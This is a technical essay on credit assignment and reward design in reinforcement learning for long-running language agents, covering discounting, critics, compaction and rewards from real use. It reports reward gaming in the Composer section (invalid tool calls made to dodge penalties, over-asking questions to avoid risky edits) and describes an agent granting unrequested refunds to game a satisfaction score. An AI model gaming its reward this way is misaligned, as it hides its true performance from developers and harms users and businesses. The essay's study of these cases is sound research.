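C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. The penalty grows by (1 + kx)^(−q) per unit of x. For example, if k = 0.1, q = 0.5 and x is the number of turns, going from 10 turns to 20 adds 6.4 to the penalty, while going from 300 to 310 adds 1.8. Cursor reasons that a user notices extra effort on a quick request much more than on a job that takes hundreds of tool calls. The effect of a discount also flattens out, and does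 so faster. At γ = 0.99, the same ten extra turns lower the discounted reward 18 times as much in the short attempt as in the long one.

The two differ in how they treat failure. Under a discount, a failed attempt is worth zero however long it takes, so an agent never gains by giving up. Cursor's formula depends only on x, so a long failure scores lower than a short one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success if it continues for another 100 turns, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.002. Continuing adds 0.1 on average but subtracts 0.2 in penalties, so training would favour stopping. With a discount of 0.998 per turn, continuing is still worth 0.08.

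The effect of a small penalty on training also depends on the algorithm. Suppose eight attempts all pass, and the penalty lowers four of the scores to 0.99 and four to 0.98. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is 0.005 here, so the faster attempts get an advantage of +1 and the slower ones −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Cursor leaves out this division, partly because it magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts. The advantages are then +0.005 and −0.005, so speed matters much less than correctness.

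The difference most relevant to premise 3 is how each method spreads the reward over the attempt. Composer 2's penalty lowers the final reward, but every turn still receives the same amount. Under a true discount of 0.99 per turn, turn 20 would receive about 6% of the final reward. Ayoub and colleagues' method resembles a length penalty in this respect, because GRPO applies the discounted score to the whole answer.

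The difference between a discount and a length penalty is clearer when rewards arrive partway through an episode. Suppose two attempts both last 300 turns. One earns 0.5 at turn 50 and nothing more, and the other earns 0.6 at turn 300. A length penalty subtracts the same amount from both, so the second attempt still scores higher. A discount of 0.99 per turn, counted from the start, reduces the first reward to 0.30 and the second to 0.03, so the agent learns to prefer the earlier reward.

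*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a reward for speed that falls as an attempt's running time rises relative to a reference time for the task. MiniMax wants to encourage agents to run tools in parallel when the order doesn't matter, since two attempts can do equivalent work in very different amounts of time. Because the reward depends on the reference time, a task isn't penalized for being long. An attempt that takes ten hours on a task with a ten-hour reference time gets the same speed reward as one that takes an hour on a task with a one-hour reference time.

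| Change to an attempt | Discount per turn | Composer 2's penalty | MiniMax-M2's speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 extra turns before the tests pass | Less reward | Less reward | Less reward |
| Five commands in one turn instead of five turns | More reward | More reward | More reward, if they run in parallel |
| A 40-minute wait within one turn | No change | No change | Less reward |
| An intermediate reward arrives sooner, in an attempt of the same length | More reward | No change | No change |

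Length and time penalties therefore encourage agents to finish sooner without making them favour early rewards over late ones. Groundwork still increases the total reward if it raises the final score by more than the penalty for the extra turns, and under Cursor's curve each extra turn adds less to the penalty as the job gets longer. The penalty in *SWE-MILE* doesn't apply to groundwork, because it counts only the turns after the code is good enough to pass.

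A length penalty discourages one kind of slow-payoff behaviour. If the repository agent sets up an account it doesn't need, it uses up a turn, so an otherwise identical attempt without the account would score slightly higher. In a 300-turn build, though, the difference is a single turn at the point where each extra turn adds the least penalty, and ordinary variation between attempts could easily hide it.

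## How a final reward reaches early decisions

Even without a discount, the agent learns correctly from a late score only if the algorithm can identify which early actions helped to earn it, as premise 4 assumes. The group-relative methods used for the longest published episodes do not separate these actions from the rest, because they give every token in an attempt the same advantage.

### Judging one choice takes thousands of episodes

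Suppose the repository agent sometimes rereads the specification before choosing a database layout, and that rereading raises its chance of passing the tests from 50% to 52%. Of every 100 attempts with rereading, 52 pass and reinforce the habit while 48 fail and discourage it, so the model has to learn from the small difference between the two.

To tell such a difference from luck, one could compare the pass rates of attempts with and without rereading. If there are n attempts of each kind, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), the standard error. With 5,000 attempts of each kind, the standard error is one percentage point. A two-point lift is then two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for treating an effect as real. That makes 10,000 episodes in all. For any lift d from a starting point near 50%, the total is roughly:

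Episodes needed ≈ 4/d²

A half-point lift therefore takes 160,000 episodes.

If the choice came up in every attempt, the roughly 24,600 attempts that trained Alibaba's flagship model would be enough to detect the two-point lift but not the half-point one. Alibaba makes 16 attempts at each task in an update, far too few to judge a decision that matters only in that task, such as how one program should store its data. But every task can provide evidence about a habit like rereading the specification. Group-relative training is therefore better at teaching general early habits than particular early decisions, unless those decisions make a large difference.

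Each update shifts the model slightly based on the evidence in the batch, even if that evidence is uncertain, and over many updates the errors tend to cancel. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward is pass or fail and the attempts come from the current model, the expected group-relative update points in the direction that raises the chance of success. So GRPO carries a late reward back to early actions, but with a lot of noise.

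Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured some of that noise in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores by typing commands. They looked at actions the agent took in identical situations across attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions got credit in some attempts and blame in others. An action followed by success half the time should get both, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that much of each update cancels out.

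Longer episodes make individual choices harder to judge. Suppose an episode consists of m equally important choices between two options, which together decide whether it passes. Each choice then changes the chance of passing by about 1/√m, so judging one takes about 4m episodes. Going from 10 choices to 300 shrinks the effect of each from about 32 percentage points to about 6, and raises the number of episodes needed from 40 to 1,200. If each episode is also 30 times as long, the total running time grows 900-fold.

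### What a critic adds

A critic can reduce this noise, because its predictions give the algorithm something to judge a choice by besides the final result. When γ is 1 and the only reward, R, comes at the last step, T, the advantage formula given earlier becomes:

Âₜ = λᵀ⁻ᵗ·R + (1 − λ)·[V(sₜ₊₁) + λ·V(sₜ₊₂) + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹·V(s_T)] − V(sₜ)

Everything before the final minus sign is a weighted average of the actual result and the critic's later predictions. Lowering the trace parameter λ moves weight from the result to the predictions, but the weights still add up to 1. A discount factor below 1 reduces that total.

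Suppose a good database layout at turn 20 raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.6. With λ at 0.99 per turn, the final score has a weight of 0.99²⁸⁰, or 6%, and the critic's predictions have the other 94%. The table shows how much more credit the good layout gets, on average, than an ordinary one.

| γ | λ | Critic | Extra credit for the good layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | Accurate | 0.1 |
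| 1 | 0.99 | Predicts 0.5 until the end | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 1 | Any | 0.006 |

If the critic assigns the same value to a good layout as to an ordinary one, the lower λ has the same effect as a discount. Bai and colleagues show that, when λ is below 1, a critic's errors bias the update only if they depend on what the agent did earlier. A critic that is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere doesn't bias the update, but one that undervalues groundwork does.

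A critic learns from the same passes and failures as everything else, but it can use evidence from some attempts to judge others. If it has learned from thousands of attempts that repositories whose packages load without errors usually pass, it can credit a layout that leads to such a repository, even if no earlier attempt used that layout.

### Why critics are coming back

GRPO became popular partly because it doesn't need a critic, which is usually a second network about as large as the model. Developers have started using critics again largely because of long episodes, since finished attempts become stale before the slowest one in their group ends.

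Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, make only one attempt at each task and train on it as soon as it finishes. Their method, SAO, has no group to compare an attempt with, so it relies on a critic. They found that the critic needs careful handling:

- They train it before the agent's own training starts, because an untrained critic gives misleading advantages.
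- They update it twice for every update of the agent.
- They freeze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, because training these made the critic unstable.

SAO also excludes tool output from the advantage calculation and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. If the repository agent wrote 100,000 of its episode's 600,000 tokens, the reward would have to travel back over 100,000 steps instead of 600,000 to reach the first action.

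SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 23.0% to 29.8%. A version of GRPO with the same safeguard against stale data raised it to 27.0%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for which the model could run Python, it scored 97.3% with SAO and 93.5% with this version of GRPO. When Hou and colleagues replaced SAO's critic with a running average of recent rewards, the AIME score fell to 79.8%, so the critic accounts for much of SAO's performance.

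The critic that Hou and colleagues trained in advance isn't public, so Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested training without it, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For about the first 30 updates, their critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average result. After 100 updates, the model trained with a critic was 6.0 points behind GRPO on mathematics problems solved over several turns with Python. After 500, it was 1.4 points ahead on those problems but still 1.7 points behind on problems answered in a single response.

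Bai and colleagues argue that an attempt with tools contains separate plans, commands and mistakes that a critic can learn to tell apart, while a single written solution has fewer distinct parts. If they are right, critics would be more useful for agents than they were for the reasoning models on which GRPO became established.

The paper's method, Li2SAO, starts with groups of eight attempts while training the critic. It switches to single attempts once the critic can reliably distinguish successes from failures, which took about 140 updates. With tools, its final score was 64.6%, compared with 61.8% for GRPO. Training took 33.1 hours. GRPO took 48.7 hours with the same division of processors and 39.6 hours with a division that suited it better.

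Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns at Z.ai, report that SAO was also used at a much larger scale, as part of GLM-5.2's training. The review of GLM-5.2 cited earlier lists the model's specific methods as undisclosed. *CompactionRL*, by an overlapping group of researchers, reports that GLM-5.2's training also used a second method, designed for episodes that include summaries.

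### Carrying credit across summaries

*CompactionRL* uses a critic on chains of contexts linked by summaries, like those in Cursor's training. The model continues from each summary and the two most recent turns. It writes at most three summaries, so an attempt has at most four segments of work. As at Cursor, the final reward is the only training signal for both the work and the summaries.

The discount factor γ is 1, so premise 3 holds here even though the method uses a critic. The trace parameter depends on length:

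λ = 1 − 1/(1.5·l)

Here l is the response length in tokens. If an attempt is a single segment of l tokens, the final score's weight at the first token is λˡ, which is about 0.51 however long the attempt is. With a fixed λ below 1, the weight would shrink as attempts got longer. In one of the experiments, the model wrote about 40,000 tokens in an average training attempt, and a fixed λ of 0.9999 would reduce the final score's weight at the first token to about 2%.

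Summaries complicate the calculation. To save time, *CompactionRL* computes the advantages for each segment separately, with the final reward placed at the end of every segment. An action in the first segment then looks much closer to the end of the job than it really was. To correct for this, the algorithm scales down the advantages of earlier segments:

Adjusted advantage = λᴺ × advantage within the segment

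N is the number of tokens the model writes in all later segments. The paper defines l only as "the response length", which could mean the length of the whole episode or of one segment, and the size of the adjustment depends on which is meant. The table shows both readings for an episode with four equal segments, leaving out the summaries.

| | If l is the whole episode | If l is one segment |
|---|---|---|
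| Advantages in segment 1 multiplied by | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Segment 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Segment 3 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Segment 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the final score at the first token | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Here, l is probably the length of the whole episode. Hou and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, apply the same formula to whole attempts, although theirs contain no summaries. The results for summaries are stronger evidence. Suppose that in a 40,000-token episode, the model writes a 1,000-token summary followed by 20,000 tokens of work. If l is the length of the whole episode, the summary keeps 72% of its credit. If l is the length of the summary, it keeps about two millionths, which is too little to learn from.

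But the model did learn from its summaries. When *CompactionRL* left their tokens out of the update, GLM-4.5-Air's score fell from 66.4% to 64.5% on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 26.2% to 21.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The summaries also grew longer and more detailed over training when the update included them, and shorter when it didn't.

### Does the scaling bring discounting back?

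In the ordinary advantage formula, a λ below 1 moves weight from the final score to the critic's later predictions. *CompactionRL* instead scales down the whole advantage of an early segment, including the critic's part, and nothing from later segments makes up the difference. Even with a perfect critic, a good decision in the first of four segments gets 61% of the credit it would otherwise get. An exact calculation would avoid this loss, but each segment would then depend on the results of later ones, so the algorithm could no longer process them in parallel.

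If l is the length of the whole episode, this discount is mild and, unlike a fixed γ, doesn't get much stronger as episodes grow. The factor for the first segment stays above about 0.51 no matter how many segments are added. For an episode in which the model writes 100,000 tokens, λ is about 0.999993. With γ fixed at that value, the first turn of an episode ten times as long would receive only about a thousandth of the reward, compared with about half under the length-dependent rule.

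The scaling mainly makes early behaviour change more slowly than late behaviour during training. It does not give the agent a reason to prefer early rewards to late ones, because each episode has only one reward.

The scaling also raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 63.0% to 66.4% on the bug-fixing sample and from 22.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench. This is consistent with the final score being a noisy measure of early actions. Placing it at the end of the first segment gives those actions a strong signal, but most of that signal comes from what happened later, so weakening it can help.

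A group-relative alternative that gave all segments the same advantage reached 61.8% and 21.3% with about the same number of attempts. The critic may not explain the whole gap, because details unrelated to it can matter just as much. When *CompactionRL* stopped weighting every token equally in the update, its score fell to 60.0%.

A separate test shows why it is useful to give summaries credit. The researchers kept the working agent the same, and it fixed between 49.0% and 55.5% of bugs depending on which model wrote its summaries. In one failed attempt by an agent trained without compaction, the summary listed an old database error as current, although a later test run had succeeded, and the agent kept trying to fix it.

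These settings come from experiments on two smaller models, and GLM-5.2 may have used different ones. Z.ai's published material on GLM-5.3 suggests that the company still uses this approach.

### Critics are least reliable far from the reward

To credit early actions properly, a critic has to rank better actions above worse ones. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and played the task out several times from each to estimate how good it was. They then checked how often the critic ranked two actions in the same order as these estimates.

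The critic ranked actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its rankings were close to guessing for the third of decisions furthest from the end. Its predictions of the final reward were also less accurate further from the end, and its ability to rank actions rose and fell during training.

The method may make the critic look worse than it is. Early actions probably differ less in their effect on the result than late ones, and a few playouts can't reliably rank two actions whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points. Even a perfect critic would then appear to do no better than chance. But the practical problem remains, because a critic in ordinary training has to learn from outcomes that are just as noisy.

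To improve the critic, Liu, Kai and colleagues gave it a second output that predicts the probability of completing the task. Their method, SCALE, gives an action positive credit when this probability rises afterwards and negative credit when it falls. It also measures how accurate the predictions are in the current batch and relies on them less when accuracy is low.

On AppWorld, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.1% with SCALE and 26.7% with an ordinary critic. GRPO, which uses no critic, reached 31.7%. When SCALE used only the immediate change in the predicted probability after each action, its score fell to 31.1%. The prediction made just after an action was evidently a poor guide to the action's value, and including changes over the following steps made the estimate much better.

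This supports keeping λ close to 1, as SAO and *CompactionRL* do. In an attempt without summaries, the actual result provides about half of the weight at the first token, which limits the harm if the critic can't accurately estimate the value of such an early state.

### Credit for the next milestone

Another way to reduce the noise is to reward early actions for something nearer than the final result. Wang, Yan and colleagues' method, BEACON, does this with milestones, which a program can detect from changes in the environment. In ALFWorld, for instance, picking up the right object is one milestone and heating it is another. BEACON works in three steps:

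1. It divides each attempt into segments that end at a milestone.
2. It rewards every action in a completed segment, and multiplies the reward by 0.95 for each step between the action and the milestone.
3. It compares actions only with those in other attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

With BEACON, an agent that finds and heats an egg but puts it in the wrong place still gets credit for the first two milestones. Under GRPO alone, the attempt counts as a complete failure. Between 39% and 47% of attempts in GRPO training were partial successes like this one. With BEACON, the model learned from 82.0% of attempts, up from 23.7%.

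BEACON's advantage over GRPO was greatest on the longest tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short ALFWorld tasks and 53.5% of long ones, while BEACON succeeded on 96.8% and 92.9%. But a task counts as long here if its best solution takes more than seven steps.

BEACON assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This is reasonable for picking up an egg, but less so for building software. Suppose the first milestone in the repository task is a working package. An agent that builds only that package might finish in 10 turns, while one that first writes shared code for all nine packages might take 20. An action 10 turns before the milestone earns 0.60 of the milestone reward, and one 20 turns before it earns 0.36, so this part of the credit favours the agent that skips the shared code. Only the GRPO part, which still depends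 on the final score, can favour writing the shared code first.

The same goes for the unneeded account in the repository example. If the account helped the agent only near the end of the build, milestone credit wouldn't reinforce setting it up. The final score could reinforce it, but if the account raised the chance of passing by half a percentage point, it would take about 160,000 episodes to distinguish that effect from chance, more than six times as many as Alibaba used for its flagship model. An accurate critic could reinforce setting up the account much sooner.

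### Longer reach or finer detail

Research on credit is therefore moving in two directions. Some methods carry the final reward further back, across tool output, summaries and very long responses. Others, such as BEACON and *ProCredit*, base more of an early action's credit on nearby results. *ProCredit* does this by checking progress after every turn. Premise 4 depends on the first kind. The second kind makes training more efficient, but the more weight a developer puts on nearby results, the less an early action's credit depends on how the episode ends.

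A method can also give each action its own credit without shortening the period over which rewards count. SCALE scores individual actions by their effect on whether the whole task succeeds.

| Method | What an early action gets credit for | Size of the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's GSPO | The final score, shared equally | About two hours on one model, and up to about 700,000 tokens on a larger one |
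| SAO | The final score and the critic's later predictions | Up to 300 turns in coding tests |
| *CompactionRL* | The same within a segment, scaled down for earlier segments | About 40,000 written tokens on average in training |
| Li2SAO | The final score, then also the critic's predictions | Up to 16 turns in the main tests |
| SCALE | The final reward and changes in the predicted chance of success | About 7 to 19 steps on three of the benchmarks |
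| BEACON | The next milestone and the final score | More than 7 steps in the best solution of a "long" task |

On ALFWorld, neither direction is clearly ahead. SCALE scored slightly higher overall, with 93.4% to BEACON's 91.4% for the smallest model and 97.4% to 94.5% for a larger one. On the long tasks alone, BEACON led 92.9% to 82.6% with the smallest model, and the two scored almost the same with the larger one. SCALE has the practical advantage of not needing anyone to define milestones. Its critic may be least accurate on long tasks, which would fit the finding that critics are least accurate on early actions.

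Most of these tests are far smaller than the training runs where developers would want to use the methods. The experiments with the longest published episodes assign credit least selectively, and most of the evidence for more selective methods comes from tasks of a few dozen steps or fewer. SAO and *CompactionRL* come closest to closing this gap, because Z.ai used both for a large commercial model, but their published experiments are still much shorter than Alibaba's repository builds. In a 300-turn episode, the first decision is more than ten times as far from the reward as in a typical ALFWorld task, where the critic's rankings of early actions were already close to guessing.

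## Rewards taken from real use and how late they arrive

Nearly every reward described so far comes from a simulated task, and the score is ready soon after the agent stops. A developer can also take rewards from real use, such as whether a user keeps the agent's code or a customer returns with the same complaint. These rewards can't arrive until the event happens, and faster hardware won't shorten that wait.

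How late a reward arrives depends on the reward window, the period after an action during which events can still change that action's reward. If a developer checks after one hour whether a user has kept an edit, the window is one hour, and a bug that the user finds the next day has no effect on training. Premise 5 is partly a claim that these windows are getting longer.

Rewards from real use can arrive sooner than simulated ones. Users mostly react to an edit by Cursor's Composer within an hour, while in Alibaba's simulated repository builds, the score came an average of almost two hours after the first action.

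### From single suggestions to whole edits

Cursor first trained on real use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

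0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

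With this method, the reward arrives within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar method for Composer, which carries out whole requests. (SpaceX has since acquired Cursor and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.) Each cycle has four steps:

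1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and collects billions of tokens from their sessions with it.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites and, if nothing has got significantly worse, releases it to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

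Cursor did this because a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user. Models that imitate users exist, but their errors carry over into training. Simulated computers are imperfect too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish fake environments from real ones, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

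Jackson and colleagues don't publish the full reward. Part of it depends on the edits the model makes, and readers can partly infer the rest from the results they chose to report. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, the training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post doesn't give margins of error. It also doesn't define how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, so the first figure could describe edits that survived an hour or a month.

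### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. If training makes every other response to a hard request less likely but does not penalize invalid calls, they become more likely even without a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

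Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking was always the safer choice. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and it changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have collapsed. A longer window might have prevented the decline, because a reward based on whether the user had a working feature by the end of the day would have counted endless questions as a failure.

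Jackson and colleagues argue that taking rewards from real use makes a model more likely to game them, but also makes gaming harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps Cursor repair the reward. This is convincing for faults users notice quickly, but a security hole that nobody finds for six months earns the same reward as sound code.

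Cursor expects agents to take on longer jobs in the background and return to the user only every few hours. It expects fewer user reactions to learn from, but more information in each because the user will be judging a complete piece of work. Cursor says it is adapting its training to this. Longer jobs would lengthen the episode and the delay between the agent's first action and the reward. They wouldn't necessarily lengthen the delay between the agent finishing and the user reacting, since the user could still judge the work on the day it was delivered.

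### A 30-day reward is 144 checkpoints late

Suppose Cursor wanted to reward only edits that are still in the codebase after 30 days. Thirty days is 720 hours, so with a new checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would have replaced the model 144 times before it knew the reward. In general:

Age of the data in checkpoints = reward delay ÷ time between checkpoints

| Time between checkpoints | Age with a one-day delay | Age with a 30-day delay | Checkpoints in a year |
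|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (Tab, at the slow end) | 12 | 360 | 4,380 |
| 5 hours (Composer) | 4.8 | 144 | 1,752 |
| 1 week | Under 1 | 4.3 | 52 |
| 30 days | Under 1 | 1 | 12 |

Cursor tries to train each checkpoint only on data from that checkpoint or one very close to it. Even then, according to Jackson and colleagues, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch. They expect older data to make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

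Snowflake's Arctic-SWE discards attempts more than four or eight updates old. If Cursor applied the eight-update limit and each checkpoint counted as one update, the longest usable reward delay would be 40 hours. To use rewards that arrive after 30 days under the same limit, Cursor would have to release checkpoints at least 90 hours apart, giving up 17 of every 18 updates.

If each of the 144 updates is small, they are less of a problem than the number suggests. The problem depends on how differently the current model would act, and 144 small updates may change that less than one large one. Still, a company that gains from frequent updates has a reason to prefer rewards that arrive within a few hours.

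### Three ways to use a late result

One option is to correct for the age of the data with Arctic-SWE's weighting, which compares how likely the current and old models are to take each action. Suppose that a month ago, Composer wrote automated tests alongside 20% of its edits, and the edits with tests turn out to last longer. If the current model writes tests with only 2% of its edits, those older edits with tests get a tenth of their normal weight. If the share had instead risen from 2% to 20%, the weight should be 10, but Arctic-SWE caps it at 2.

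With this correction, real late results still count, so training can reinforce habits whose benefits take time to appear, but only after a delay. If writing tests annoys users who want a quick answer, the fast rewards can weaken that habit for 144 checkpoints before the first evidence of its benefit arrives.

A second option is to train a predictor on old records of which edits lasted 30 days, and use it to score new edits immediately. The age of the records then matters less, because the predictor scores what the current model has just written. The immediate reward can also reinforce behavior whose benefits take a month to appear, provided that the predictor recognizes it. For example, if repositories with an extra access account had tended to do better over the following month, the predictor could reward the agent within seconds of setting one up. As with predicted scores for unfinished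 attempts, the agent may learn only to raise the predicted score, without becoming more successful.

The third option is a proxy, an early event that tends to go with the late result, such as the edit surviving its first hour. Proxies are plentiful and easy to collect, but a late benefit adds nothing to the reward unless it also shows up in the proxy. Proxies can also reward actions that raise the score but harm the business. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a test in which a customer-service agent counts an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score is at least 90. The agent has a record of past results, in which refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy succeeded 2% of the time. A customer then asks what the exchange policy is. An agent that follows the record will offer a refund that nobody requested, and the cost to the company appears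 only later, outside the score. The record in this test is part of the agent's instructions, but training on the same score would push a model in the same direction.

### Customer service

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, trains a model called Fin Apex to answer its clients' customers. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the training used reinforcement learning based on whether real conversations ended with the problem resolved. Fin Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues without a person's help, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Fin's product page, Apex 2.0 gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than 1.0, and the models train on past conversations with identifying details removed.

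The reward window depends on what counts as a resolved conversation. Under the definition Intercom uses to bill clients, given in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom reverses the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In an older version of the page, customers had 24 hours to return and indicate whether the answer had helped.

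If a customer gives up in frustration and leaves, the conversation still counts as resolved under these rules, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. The training reward may be stricter than the billing rule, since VentureBeat describes the model as learning to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated. Under either rule, most of the evidence arrives during the conversation or soon after.

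### Advertising

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model, AdLlama, to rewrite advertisements on Facebook. Meta first trained a predictor on old advertisements that had run with the same image but several different texts, to predict which of two texts would get more clicks. AdLlama's reward was the predictor's score minus a penalty for length. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama's click-through rate was 6.7% higher than that of a model trained to imitate good advertisements.

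AdLlama is trained to maximize predicted clicks, which stand in for purchases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers' real goal is usually a purchase, but purchases are too rare and noisy to train on. Training therefore doesn't directly reward text that attracts fewer clicks but more buyers. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also rewards clicks, measured as the improvement over human-written text for the same product.

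### Recommendation

Companies that recommend videos or posts have worked on late rewards for longer, because they earn more from users who keep coming back than from a single click. Most of their systems aren't language-model agents, but their rewards also arrive late.

*RecoMind* (2025) trains a video recommender to account for how each choice affects the rest of the session, but not later sessions. In a test on a platform with 40 million users, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and long viewings by 15.81% compared with a recommender that picks the best next video.

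Keeping users for weeks is harder to reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trains on what users do shortly after a recommendation, because evidence of retention is late, sparse and hard to trace to any one item. It warns that a fixed proxy can stop matching long-term value as users' interests change. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses a somewhat delayed proxy, whether users return to items they have saved, and reports better retention in an experiment on 24 million users.

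*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) has the longest window. Its method aims to maximize the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a video author. On the Chinese platform Kuaishou, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The retention gain is very valuable at Kuaishou's size, but a company with a few thousand users could not have detected it, which suggests that the link between one recommendation and a late outcome can be very weak.

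| System | What earns the reward | Reward window |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | The user accepts a suggestion | Seconds |
| AdLlama | A predicted click | From seeing the advertisement to clicking |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | Mostly within an hour |
| *RecoMind* | Viewing during a visit | One session |
| Fin Apex | A resolved conversation | The conversation, possibly plus the time allowed for a return |
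| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Returning to a saved item | Until the user's next visit to it |
| Kuaishou's recommender | A viewer's dealings with an author | In principle, as long as the relationship lasts |

Late results can also affect a system without entering its reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains on users' answers to short questionnaires, then checks the new version against a seven-day measure of retention. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) note that similar live tests of coding agents take weeks. A company that keeps whichever version does better after several weeks selects for slow payoffs. But the selection is crude, because each test yields one choice between whole versions, while training adjusts the model for each action. An agent's habit of setting up extra accounts could survive such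 a test because the winning version had it, but the test couldn't select for that habit separately.

### Could real use become the main source of training?

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies are discarding their most valuable data. He estimates that they devote 30% to 50% of their computing power to serving users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He says companies discover only through real use what people want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but never had an internship.

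The amount of data supports him. Fin handles about two million conversations a week, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At Fin's rate, it would take around 50 minutes to collect the 10,000 episodes needed to detect a habit that raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, if the choice came up in every conversation.

Researchers are also training models on ordinary conversation, which has no numerical score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model towards the reply it would have given had it known the user's next message in advance. OpenClaw-RL, a Princeton University system covered in The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, uses a second model to rate each action as good, bad or neutral from what happens next, such as a user repeating a question. Both methods use only the feedback that arrives within one turn.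 *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains on real conversations, but its experiments used a fixed collection and left continuous learning from a deployed model for later work.

One obstacle, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out, is that the company training a model usually can't access the environments where customers use it. Cursor has an advantage because its own editor records what happens to the code. A company that only sells access to a model may see the request and the reply but never learn whether the program worked.

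A more basic obstacle is that developers can't replay real events. Nobody can give 16 agents the same customer at the same moment. Patel thinks this partly explains why, as of June 2026, models were improving more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. Amazon, for instance, would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but the agents are then training in a simulation again. Similarly, a trading agent can practise on recorded prices, but the record doesn't include how other traders would have responded to its orders.

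A developer who can't repeat the same task has to rely on a critic, as in the single-attempt method SAO, or on a very large number of episodes. There are enough support conversations for the second approach, but too few new companies. Detecting a two-percentage-point increase in a start-up's chance of survival would take about 10,000 start-ups and several years of waiting.

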